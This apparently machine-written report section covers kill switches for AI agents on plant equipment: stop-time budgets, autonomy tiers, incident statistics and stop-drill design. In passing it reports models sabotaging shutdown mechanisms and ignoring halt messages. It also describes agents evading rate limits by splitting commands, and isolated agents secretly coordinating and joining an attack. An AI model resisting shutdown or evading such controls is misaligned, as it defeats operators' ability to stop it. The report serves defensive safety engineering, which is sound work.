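The laws and guidance above do not specify a stop time. In March 2026, two papers from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud and AI security, proposed specific limits. One sorts AI agents into six levels of autonomy and calls for a kill switch with a response time of under one minute at Level 4. The other calls for a hard stop within sixty seconds for AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk.

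### Where the figure stands

Both papers are AI-assisted texts that are unofficial or still drafts. Neither is an adopted standard, so an owner who misses the one-minute limit does not break any rule.

The Cloud Security Alliance's official work on catastrophic risk began later, in June 2026, when it started the *Catastrophic Risk Annex* to extend its AI Controls Matrix, a set of controls for AI systems. Specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are drafting the new controls. Pilot audits of real organisations will follow in 2027, and the annex is due that December. One aim, according to the alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex*, is to demonstrate that kill switches and rollback mechanisms "function under pressure". The project's description gives no stop time, so an official figure, if there is one, may be more than a year away.

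The paper that sets out the six levels also recommends at most Level 1 for actions with physical impact. An agent that heats a vessel or moves a robot should therefore never reach Level 4, where the one-minute limit applies. An owner who adopts that limit for such an agent ignores the paper's Level 1 restriction.

The one-minute limit applies to every agent at that level, whatever the agent controls, so it cannot be based on how quickly any particular process can cause harm. One minute may be a sensible target for cutting off software that sends emails or edits files, but a plant's owner has to check whether the equipment could cause harm sooner.

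The limit also needs a defined start and end. Requiring the agent to send its last command within a minute of the button press is much weaker than requiring the process to reach a safe state in that time, because a valve or heater may need another half minute to respond. Starting the minute at the wrong command would be stricter still, because the minute would include the time a person takes to notice the error.

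Other proposed figures are much shorter. The Cyber Strategy Institute's *AI SAFE² v3.0*, a framework of 161 controls, requires a "500ms kill-switch tree" for agents that start other agents. Software on a working network may be able to stop within half a second, but few valves close that fast, and closing one that quickly on a long pipe can cause a damaging pressure wave.

ISO 13855 and IEC 61511 base their requirements on the timing of a particular machine or plant, not on the fixed 10-millisecond limit that one preprint attributes to safety standards. In the humanoid robot cell, the light curtain alone takes 11 milliseconds to detect a person, so the cell would exceed a 10-millisecond limit for the whole stop before the robot began to brake. Ten milliseconds is plausible for a single component, such as the cell's input module.

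### A limit worked out for one vessel

An owner can instead calculate a limit from the process. In a hypothetical example, an agent controls the heating of a vessel that is 18 °C below the temperature at which it becomes dangerous. The agent can heat the vessel by up to 6 °C a minute, so the time to harm for its worst command is three minutes.

Once a person notices the fault, deciding takes 30 seconds and pressing the button takes 5. The button cancels the agent's access. When the heater's own controls detect that the agent has gone, they switch the heater off, and the temperature stops rising 30 seconds later. The stop time therefore has two parts, the agent stop and the equipment's response. The agent stop must fit into whatever the other steps leave:

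**time for the agent stop = time to harm − (noticing + deciding + pressing + equipment's response)**

Deciding to stop, pressing the button and waiting for the equipment to respond together take 65 seconds in every tier. The time to notice a mistake depends on where the person is. Someone who has just approved a command will probably watch its effect and may notice a mistake within 15 seconds. A supervisor watching several screens might take 60 seconds, and a person on call might take 300.

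| Autonomy tier | Time to notice | Time left for the agent stop | If the agent stop takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on approval | 15 s | 100 s | 40 s to spare |
| Act under supervision | 60 s | 55 s | 5 s too late |
| Act with a person on call | 300 s | None | 245 s too late |

The same one-minute stop is more than fast enough in the first of these tiers, slightly too slow in the second and useless in the third. In the second tier, where a person supervises, the vessel would end up half a degree above the danger point if it kept heating at the full rate until the stop was complete. In the third, where a person is on call, it would pass the danger point two minutes before anyone noticed.

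A faster agent stop helps only in the middle tier. With a half-second stop, as in the Cyber Strategy Institute's framework, the supervisor would finish with 54.5 seconds to spare, but the person on call would still be about three minutes late.

These results depend on the assumed times, which vary by person and by day. If the supervisor is on the phone and takes two minutes to notice, no time is left for the agent stop. The factor of two from the nuclear fire drills gives a stricter test, which would require the whole response to fit into half the time to harm, or 90 seconds. The agent stop could then take at most ten seconds when a person approves each action, and no agent stop would be fast enough in the other two tiers.

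The calculation also assumes that the heater stays on until the agent stop is complete. If the button switches the heater off directly, the temperature stops rising 30 seconds after the press, however long the agent stop takes. The supervisor's total falls to 125 seconds, which leaves 55 seconds to spare. A person on call would still be 185 seconds too late. The button must also lock the heater off, or the agent could switch it on again before its access is cancelled. For this vessel, a direct process stop improves safety more than a strict limit on the agent stop.

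### What other tier schemes grade

The result for each tier depends mainly on how long the person takes to notice a problem, so a useful scheme would base its tiers on where that person is and what they are watching, which most published schemes don't do.

The levels of autonomy closest to those used in this report come from Manditereza's *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, from HiveMQ, a vendor of software for moving industrial data. At Level 1, an agent watches the plant and raises alerts. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that a person approves. At Level 3, it acts alone within strict limits. At Level 4, it coordinates several systems and makes significant changes in real time without approval.

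Levels 3 and 4 differ in how much the agent may do, regardless of how closely anyone watches it. In the vessel example, the time left for the agent stop at Level 3 could be 55 seconds or zero, depending on whether the supervisor is in the control room. Manditereza covers supervision separately and asks for qualified operators to watch high-risk optimisation agents in real time. An owner who uses the four levels should therefore record the kind of supervision next to the level.

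Manditereza also wants operators to be able to suspend an agent instantly with one unambiguous command, but does not specify a time in seconds. The command should be available at workstations, on mobile devices during plant rounds and possibly on buttons in the control room. A mobile stop could let someone on call respond much sooner. Suppose the alarm sounds after 60 seconds and the person needs 30 more to check a phone, instead of four minutes to reach the control room. The time to notice the problem falls from 300 to 90 seconds, which leaves 25 seconds for the agent stop. However, the phone depends on a wireless network that may fail at the same time as other systems, and the person has to decide without seeing the vessel.

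Manditereza also suggests changing an agent's authority with the state of the plant. An agent allowed to adjust the process during steady production would only monitor it during startups, shutdowns and changes of product grade. This suits the time limit because temperatures and pressures often change fastest at those times, and the operators are already busy.

Bahidika, an independent researcher, grades single actions instead of whole agents. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, uses two criteria, the stakes of an action and how easily someone can reverse it:

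| Tier | Kind of action | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Auto | Low stakes and reversible | The system keeps a log |
| T2: Notify | Medium stakes | A person receives a notice at once and can revoke the action |
| T3: Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves beforehand |
| T4: Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | The agent may not act, or several people must authorise it |

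One agent can therefore work in several tiers during the same task. In a plant, reading a thermometer might be T1, lowering a setpoint by one degree T2, and draining a tank T3. Bahidika puts changes to the agent's own oversight in T4, which in a plant would cover its alarm limits and access rights.

The notify tier depends on a window "sufficient" to revoke the action, and the vessel example shows how to calculate that window. At full heating, the time to harm is 180 seconds. If the agent takes 60 seconds to stop and the equipment takes another 30, the person must press the button within 90 seconds of the command. Someone who receives a clear notice on the screen in front of them can probably do that, but someone on a break may not, so the same command could belong in T2 on one shift and T3 on another.

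Commands in a plant are also harder to reverse than office tasks such as deleting a file, because restoring an old setpoint does not remove the heat already in a vessel. Manditereza recommends rollback too, but acknowledges that physical equipment does not support it the way a database does. Some commands also need to be carried out together, such as raising the feed rate and making the matching change downstream. If the agent is stopped between them, more material may enter the plant than leaves it. Manditereza suggests a separate layer that checks a group of commands before any of them reaches the equipment. The agent stop could act at that layer and discard a group that has not started. Once a group has started, the plant's controllers have to finish it or move the equipment to a safe state.

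### A pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika tested the four action tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that held 1,449 incidents in April 2026. Annotators had classified 214 of them under a newer scheme, and 177 of those had usable grades for both autonomy and harm. Bahidika's rules put 121 incidents in T1, 9 in T2, 6 in T3 and 41 in T4, the forbidden tier.

All 41 incidents in T4 involved tangible harm, because the rules place every such case there. In 26 of them the system had medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika argues that enforcing the tiers would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in those cases. The argument is circular because the tier depends on the outcome, which nobody knows when an agent sends a command. The same wrong command to a valve would fall into T4 if it injured someone and into T1 if it did no harm.

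The paper is also inconsistent about the other 15 harmful cases. Its text places them in the notify tier because the systems had low autonomy, but its rules and the total of 41 place them in the forbidden tier.

Low autonomy does not guarantee safety. Tangible harm occurred in 15 of 98 incidents with low autonomy (15 percent), 11 of 27 with medium autonomy (41 percent) and 15 of 52 with high autonomy (29 percent). These percentages are shares of reported incidents, not rates of harm per hour of operation. The database also goes back to 1983, so it is not a sample of today's AI agents.

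Bahidika acknowledges that one person applied the rules in the pilot, that there was no separate set of incidents to test them on, and that the analysis assumed perfect enforcement. Pairs of annotators had moderate to substantial agreement on the resulting tier, which supports the idea that people can sort past incidents into tiers fairly consistently. The pilot did not measure how quickly anyone noticed or stopped a system.

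### Checkpoints and gates

A 55-page profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, extends NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* describes and criticises the profile. The profile defines six autonomy levels, L0 to L5. It recommends that a person check on an agent when the agent crosses a threshold, such as a certain time without supervision or a certain number of requests to other software. It also recommends an automated emergency shutdown when an agent breaches a limit, with a manual shutdown as the last resort.

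The main objection is that these checkpoints come too late. An agent may search for data, make a plan, hand part of the work to another agent and act before it reaches a threshold. The critique recommends a gate instead, which makes the agent wait for approval before it carries out a sensitive action. Its author promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, so the critique is not neutral, but the vessel example supports the objection. A checkpoint after ten minutes without supervision would come seven minutes after the vessel had become dangerous.

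But the critique does not address the burden of approvals, which led Google to let its cooling system act directly. A plant can limit approvals by requiring them only for commands that would cause harm before people could stop them.

With a person on call and a one-minute agent stop, the full response to a fault in the vessel takes 425 seconds. A command to heat by 6 °C a minute leaves 180 seconds before harm, so a person must approve it first. A command to heat by 2 °C a minute leaves 540 seconds, so it can pass without approval. The plant's controllers have to compare the response time with the time to harm, because an agent that misreads the temperature would also misjudge how long is left.

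The critique also objects that the profile relies on fixed permissions even though agents change their plans and tools as they work. This is a serious weakness for office software, but fixed permissions are easier to maintain in a plant, where the list of valves and heaters seldom changes and an agent has no good reason to gain access to more of them during a task.

The critique's third objection is that the profile does not explain how a stop would still work if an agent tried to get around it, even though the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 cases. A stop path that the agent cannot reach, such as a button wired directly to the heater's power supply, answers much of this objection for the equipment. The agent may still resist losing its access to other software.

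### Slowing the agent down to gain time

If people cannot respond sooner, the owner can limit the process so that it takes longer to cause harm. For example, if the vessel's controller limits heating to 2 °C a minute, the time to harm rises from 180 to 540 seconds. If a person on call still notices after 300 seconds, 175 seconds are left for the agent stop, so a one-minute stop works in the tier where no stop worked before.

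The owner can also start from the people and calculate how fast the agent may heat the vessel:

**fastest heating = temperature margin ÷ total response time**

With a margin of 18 °C and an agent stop that takes 60 seconds, the limits are:

| Autonomy tier | Total response time | Fastest heating | Fastest heating with a safety factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on approval | 140 s | 7.7 °C a minute | 3.9 °C a minute |
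| Act under supervision | 185 s | 5.8 °C a minute | 2.9 °C a minute |
| Act with a person on call | 425 s | 2.5 °C a minute | 1.3 °C a minute |

An owner who wants to move an agent from supervision to an on-call arrangement would therefore have to cut its heating limit by more than half. This lets everyone involved see what they would give up for the extra autonomy before they agree to it.

A rate limit can also make a fault take longer to notice, which the calculation above leaves out. Suppose an alarm sounds when the vessel is 6 °C above its normal temperature, and the person on call arrives four minutes later. The alarm sounds after one minute if the temperature rises at 6 °C a minute, but after three minutes at 2 °C a minute, so the time to notice grows from 300 to 420 seconds. That leaves 55 seconds for the agent stop instead of 175, so a one-minute stop is again too slow. The owner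 can fix this by setting the alarm at 3 °C above normal, which leaves 145 seconds, or by adding an alarm that responds to the agent's command before the temperature changes.

The limit also slows useful work. Warming a cold vessel by 60 °C takes ten minutes at 6 °C a minute and half an hour at 2 °C. But the slower rate is needed only near the danger point. The controller could allow full heating until the vessel is 15 °C below that point, then limit it to 2 °C a minute. An alarm at that temperature would still give people 450 seconds before the vessel becomes dangerous. A vessel that normally runs at 18 °C below the danger point would rarely get hot enough for the limit to apply, so the limit would cause almost no loss of production.

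The zone has to start earlier than this because a hot heating jacket keeps warming the vessel after the controller reduces the power. The limit should also apply only to heating, because slowing the cooling would delay the response to a real emergency.

An agent can heat a vessel too fast while obeying a badly written limit. If the controller allows at most 1 °C per command but any number of commands, the agent can send six commands in a minute and heat as fast as before. If the limit applies to each heater separately, the agent can use two heaters. The controller therefore needs to limit the vessel's total temperature rise per minute, across all commands and heaters.

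Bahidika calls the same problem in office software "tier laundering." An agent reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small messages, each harmless by itself, which together leak the contents. Bahidika proposes adding up an agent's recent actions over a sliding time window. When the total crosses a threshold, or the actions match a known pattern, the next action needs approval from a higher tier. Bahidika has not yet tested this method.

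In a plant, a sliding window can miss a slow drift. Suppose the window is ten minutes long and its threshold is 5 °C. An agent that raises the setpoint by 0.4 °C every minute adds 4 °C in any ten minutes, so it never crosses the threshold. In an hour, however, it adds 24 °C, which is more than the vessel's entire margin. The plant therefore needs a fixed upper limit on the setpoint as well as a limit on its rate of change.

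Manditereza suggests an automatic circuit breaker that restricts an agent to monitoring when the agent adjusts the process much more often than it used to. This could catch a burst of small changes but would not catch one large command. It might also restrict an agent that has a good reason to act more often, such as responding to an unusual disturbance.

Bahidika also recommends action budgets, which make an agent pause for renewed permission after it has used a set amount of money or time, or taken a set number of actions. For the vessel, the owner could set a budget of 9 °C of heating between approvals, which is half the margin. An agent that used it all at once would still leave the vessel 9 °C below the danger point. No one would have to notice anything in time, as long as the controller refused further heating and the vessel had no other source of heat.

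### When one agent starts others

A stop is harder to complete when the agent has delegated work. According to Stanford Law School's critique, shutting down the first agent does not stop the agents it has started or revoke the access keys it has given them. In the vessel example, the operator might cancel the first agent's access within a minute, but a second agent that it started to manage the heater could keep working.

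The Cyber Strategy Institute's framework requires each agent to carry a token that records which agent started it, and to use access credentials that expire quickly. Delegation may go at most three steps deep. The framework describes its 500-millisecond kill switch as a tree, which presumably means that when an operator stops one agent, the switch also stops all the agents below it.

Three steps can still produce many agents. If each agent starts five others, the first step adds 5 agents, the second adds 25 and the third adds 125, for a total of 156 including the original agent. Stopping them one after another at half a second each would take 78 seconds, more than the 55 seconds the vessel's supervisor has left. A time limit therefore has to cover stopping the last agent in the tree, and a test should include as many agents as the system allows.

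A plant can avoid most of this problem by routing every command to the equipment through a single gateway. The operator then has to close only that gateway, whether one agent or 156 were sending commands. Closing it also cuts off agents doing useful work elsewhere in the plant, unless each production unit has its own gateway. The operator must still clear the scheduler, as in the tank example.

### What delay does to a feedback loop

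The temperature keeps rising until the stop takes effect. According to control theory, the mathematics of systems that measure a process and correct it, a controller that reacts late can also make the process swing back and forth, even if each correction would have been right when the controller took the reading.

Suppose an agent cools a vessel in proportion to how far it is above its target. If the agent acts on old readings, it keeps cooling after the vessel has reached the target, then heats for too long to make up for it. In the simplest case, the gap x between the temperature and its target follows the equation:

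**dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)**

Here τ is the delay and k is the strength of the correction. With k at 0.5 per minute, a vessel 4 °C too hot cools by 2 °C a minute. How the temperature responds depends on the product k × τ. When the product is below about 0.37, the temperature returns smoothly to its target. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots and swings, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

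This agent returns the temperature to its target smoothly if the delay is no more than 44 seconds, but the swings start to grow if the delay exceeds about three minutes. A one-minute delay would cause some overshoot, but the swings would die out. With a five-minute delay, each swing would take the temperature further from its target. The agent could control the vessel smoothly at that delay only if it corrected a gap of 4 °C by no more than about 0.3 °C a minute. An agent that responds slowly must also make gradual corrections, which is another reason to have the plant's controllers limit its rate of change.

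The same applies to a person who takes over by hand. An operator who sees the effect of each adjustment only after several minutes may conclude that the first one was too small and make another. Clear instructions to change the setting once and then wait can prevent this.

Repeated stops can cause swings, but a single stop cannot, because the agent can make no further corrections. For example, a monitor might cut off the agent when the vessel gets too hot and reconnect it when the vessel has cooled, each time one minute late. If the vessel heats and cools by 6 °C a minute, its temperature goes 6 °C past the limit in both directions, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A person should therefore decide when to reconnect the agent, just as a person resets an emergency stop.

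Some processes also speed up by themselves, such as a reaction that runs away when it loses cooling. If the deviation from normal temperature starts at 1 °C and doubles every minute, it reaches 18 °C after a little over four minutes. Doubling the safety margin to 36 °C would add only one minute, whereas at a constant heating rate it would double the time to harm.

Delay is also harder to tolerate in such a process. A controller that reacts only in proportion to the deviation cannot hold the process steady if the delay exceeds 87 seconds, however strong the correction. Limiting the agent's heating doesn't limit the heat from the reaction. The owner can limit how much reactive material the agent feeds into the vessel, but must rely on automatic protection once a runaway has begun.

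## Incident records and stop drills for AI agents

The vessel calculations used assumed times for noticing, deciding and stopping. Records of past incidents show how rarely anyone stops a harmful AI system, but they contain almost no stop times, so an owner has to measure those in drills.

### What stopped AI systems in past incidents

Perez studied the May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, the public catalogue that Bahidika also used. A nonprofit maintains the database and collects reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Perez used 80 of the copy's 1,480 incidents to develop coding rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

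Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents. For each incident, each model read a summary and up to eight reports without seeing the other's answers. They decided whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements, partly by rules fixed in advance and partly case by case. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

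In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is over as a stop.

Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the other 241 incidents. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32, fewer than 3 percent of all incidents. Most stops therefore came from institutions, which seldom act within minutes. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, which was quick for a company but would be far too slow to stop a tank from overflowing.

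### Missing technology and missing authority

Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Stopping the other 632 was possible but required something that was missing: a legal or institutional power to stop the system in 506 incidents, and technology that nobody had built in 126.

| Harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share technical |
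|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Non-agentic tool | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 86% |

A court can stop a program that scores defendants by not using it. US courts kept using one such program, COMPAS, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it. When a machine is about to collide with something, an order to stop it would arrive too late, so the machine has to detect the hazard and stop itself. The cameras on the Tesla that drove under a white trailer in 2016 did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

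An agent in a plant is more like the Tesla than COMPAS, but few of the incidents involved anything like a plant. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Of the 51 physical harms in the same column, 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

The large share of cases coded as missing authority also depends on a rule in Perez's instrument that counts harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. That rule settled 78 disagreements between the two models. Counting those cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. The models had already applied the rule themselves in many other cases.

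### Autonomy, agreement and the limits of the record

Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18 percent of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23 percent of those with systems that assist a person's decision, and 32 percent of those with agentic systems. The pattern remains when Perez adjusts for the type of harm. It may reflect greater wariness of autonomous machines or the greater risks they pose, but it is not possible to tell which from the data.

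The 32 percent includes stops such as Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The suspension could prevent only further deaths, so this result does not mean that agentic systems have better stop buttons. The suspension also looks much like the mall's decision to dock its robots, which Perez does not count, so what counts as a "stop" is partly a matter of judgement.

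The two models agreed in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central (Cohen's kappa 0.47), in 80 percent on what stopped the system (0.46), and in 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible (0.32). Kappa corrects for chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases that both models agreed on and changed five. The main finding is fairly robust, because the share without a stop is 83 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The autonomy result is less certain, because the models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was.

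These figures could not give a failure rate for stop buttons even if every incident were coded perfectly, because an event seldom reaches the news or the database when an operator stops the agent before it does harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that there is no common international record of near misses. A plant's owner should log every use of the stop, because calculating a failure rate requires counts of both successful and failed stops.

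### The stand-down drill

Two articles from November 2026 propose ways to test whether AI agents can be stopped before an emergency occurs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for agents to pass a stand-down drill before they get access to real systems. In the drill, the organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and that nothing is still running.

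In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, with a message to a supplier pending and an account update queued, then withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

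Stop drills must test agents as a group, because agents that are meant to be isolated may still coordinate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the break-in before anyone had identified the attackers, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents were responsible.

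Tests of one agent at a time would have missed this cooperation. A group drill should let the agents use every shared folder, database and message queue they have in normal work. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents communicated through a store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. An owner should therefore check what the agents can actually write to instead of relying on the settings.

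The owner also has to decide which stop to test, because each leaves something running. Perez lists six places to halt an agent. Four of them matter most to a plant:

| What the operator stops | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Commands that the agent's program has already sent |
| Access to one tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server that runs the program | A new copy of the program on another server |
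| The power supply | Effects already produced elsewhere, perhaps with the logs lost |

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An emergency control may need to restrict network access and cut the links to the computers that run the model, as well as stop the agent's own processes.

### What researchers have measured

No published measurement of the time needed to stop an AI agent attached to equipment appears to exist. The closest figures measure something else.

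Test agents at the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the internet. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that on 28 July the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That hour includes the time staff took to decide, so it does not show how long the stop itself took.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports how long language models took to handle an operator's command when working with a humanoid robot. The median was 4.4 to 5.9 seconds across three cloud models in the basic setup, and the slowest 5% of commands took more than 8.5 to 13 seconds. In one long session without caching, which saves a model from reprocessing earlier text, the median rose from 17.6 seconds early on to 85 seconds near the end. An operator who types "stop" into the chat could wait that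 long for a response, whereas the humanoid cell's stop takes about a second. Drills should therefore include agents that have been working for hours.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, counted the commands agents sent after being told to halt, instead of the seconds they took to stop. The agents were checking a server's health when the message arrived. Two OpenAI models carried on in all 40 trials, sending an average of about 2.5 more commands. In half of those trials, the message came through the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

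Munirathinam then tested six models with a filter that ended the agent's loop as soon as a halt message appeared. The filter stopped the agent in all 120 trials, as its design guaranteed, while without it the same models stopped in only 28 of 120. Several of the models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but the contrast still supports putting the stop outside the model.

But software outside the model can fail too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. Five could make an agent wait for human approval, but in all five a second action could go ahead while the first was waiting, so a person who then rejected the plan was too late to stop the second action. Each of the six also had a configuration in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. A "stopped"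 message is therefore poor evidence that no more commands will follow.

### A test for an agent attached to equipment

A stop that works when the agent is idle may fail when it is busy. The test should cover at least these conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| During a command | Press the button while a valve is moving or a tool is working | The movement continues past a safe point, or the agent repeats the command |
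| Commands queued | Put commands in the scheduler and every message queue | A queued command reaches the equipment |
| Helper agents running | Let the agent start as many helpers as its settings allow | A helper sends a command or starts another agent |
| Network degraded | Delay or drop some of the messages, and in other runs cut the link | The stop waits for a message that is late or lost |
| Operator station lost | Switch off the computer that the operator normally uses | Nobody can stop the agent from another place |

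When a network link fails completely, a watchdog timer runs out and stops the machine. A slow link can be worse, because enough messages may still arrive to reset the timer while the stop command waits behind other messages. Some drills should also combine conditions, because one power fault could both slow the network and switch off the operator station.

A stop drill should measure how long after someone presses the stop button a controller accepts the agent's last command, and how long after the press the process reaches a safe state. Both times should come from the equipment's own logs or independent instruments, with synchronised clocks, because the agent's log may miss a command from a helper or a queue.

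Testers also have to keep watching for longer than the longest delay that the agent can schedule. In the tank example, the operator pressed the button at minute seven and the scheduler started the heater at minute ten, so a test that ended two minutes after the press would have recorded a success. If the agent can schedule commands days ahead, testers can inspect the queues or move the clock forward in a simulation.

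The delay before a stop takes effect also depends on when someone presses the button. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post with unsourced but plausible figures, describes how an "off" setting spreads through a typical online service. The change takes up to three seconds to copy between databases. A cache may then hold the old value for 60 seconds, and the application may check for a new value only every 60 seconds. The worst case is therefore about two minutes, and the average for presses at random moments is about half that. Someone who pressed just before both refreshes would see a stop within seconds, so testers should vary the timing at random.

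An average can also hide a dangerous stop. Suppose 18 of 20 runs take eight seconds, one takes 25 and one takes 70. The average is about 12 seconds, well under the 55 seconds the vessel's supervisor has left for the agent stop, but the 70-second run would have failed. The report should list the slowest runs under each condition and their causes. A run in which the agent never stopped has no stopping time to average, so the report has to list it as a failure.

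### Simulation, test rig and live plant

Engineers should run most trials in simulation, connecting the real agent, its helpers and the software part of the stop path to a simulated plant. They can then run hundreds of trials, press the stop button at random moments and include the worst command the agent has permission to send. However, the programmer sets how long a simulated valve takes to close, so these trials provide little information about the real equipment.

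A test rig supplies that missing part. It needs the same controllers and network equipment as the plant and at least one valve or heater of each type, with water in place of dangerous chemicals. Engineers can safely cut its power, slow its network and switch off its operator station. They can measure how long the real equipment takes to respond.

A few trials on the live plant should check whether the installation matches the test rig. They can reveal a miswired stop button, an account with too many permissions or a crew that does not know who is allowed to press the button. The automatic protection should stay on during these trials, and the agent should send only harmless commands, such as changing a setpoint by half a degree. Nobody should send the worst command to a live plant to test whether the stop is fast enough. A full process stop is best tested during a planned shutdown.

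### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a stop fails once in 100 attempts. The chance that it passes 300 independent trials in a row is:

**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049**

So if 300 trials produce no failures, the owner can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials:

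| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below 45% |
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 60 | Below 5% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

(The rough rule overstates the limit for very small numbers, so the first two rows use the exact formula.)

The same arithmetic applies to the time limit if "failure" includes any stop that takes too long. With 95 percent confidence, the slowest of 300 runs also took longer than at least 99 percent of all stops would take under the same conditions.

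With one failure in 300 trials, the owner can claim only a failure rate below about 1.6 percent. To claim a rate below 1 percent, the owner would need about 470 trials in total with no second failure. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new system and should start counting again.

An owner who spreads 300 trials evenly over the five conditions has only 60 for each. Sixty trials are enough to support a failure rate below 5 percent with, for example, a degraded network, which may well be the condition in an emergency. Supporting a rate below 1 percent for every condition takes 1,500 trials. Running 300 simulated trials cannot make up for a small number of live ones, because simulated trials support a claim only about the software. Five successful stops on the live plant still leave room for a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

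The trials also have to be independent and varied. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in one framework, each with an action that needed approval. All 577 other actions scheduled in the same step as that action went ahead without waiting for approval, but none of the 331 scheduled in a later step did. An owner could therefore run 300 trials with the second action in a later step, see no failures and still have a stop that fails whenever the two actions share a step.

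### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system tested and may not hold if the model is replaced. In Munirathinam's trials, a halt message that usually stopped one model had no effect on another. A stop outside the model depends less on the model's behaviour, but a new model may still send commands faster, start more helpers or retry a blocked command by another route.

A change to a tool can matter just as much. In Khan's tests, cancellation worked in several Python frameworks when a tool ran in the framework's main loop, but when the same tool ran on a separate thread, its action took effect after the cancellation. A programmer could move a slow tool to a separate thread to speed it up without thinking of this as a safety change. The company that serves the model can also matter. Llama 3.3 almost never produced the plan that triggers the approval fault when Khan reached it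 through one service, but did so in 8 percent of usable runs through another.

Some changes require new trials of only part of the system, rather than 300 of everything. If only the model changes, the software trials need repeating, along with a few complete stops from button to safe state, but the valve times from the test rig remain valid. If maintenance staff replace a valve with a slower one, only the new valve needs timing. The owner then has to check that the new total still fits within the time to harm.

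Unannounced changes, such as a longer cache setting or a slower network, can lengthen stop times. The site tianpan.co recommends running a timed drill every three months and comparing the result with the previous one. If a stop that took 12 seconds last quarter now takes 47, engineers should find out why, even if 47 seconds is still within the limit.
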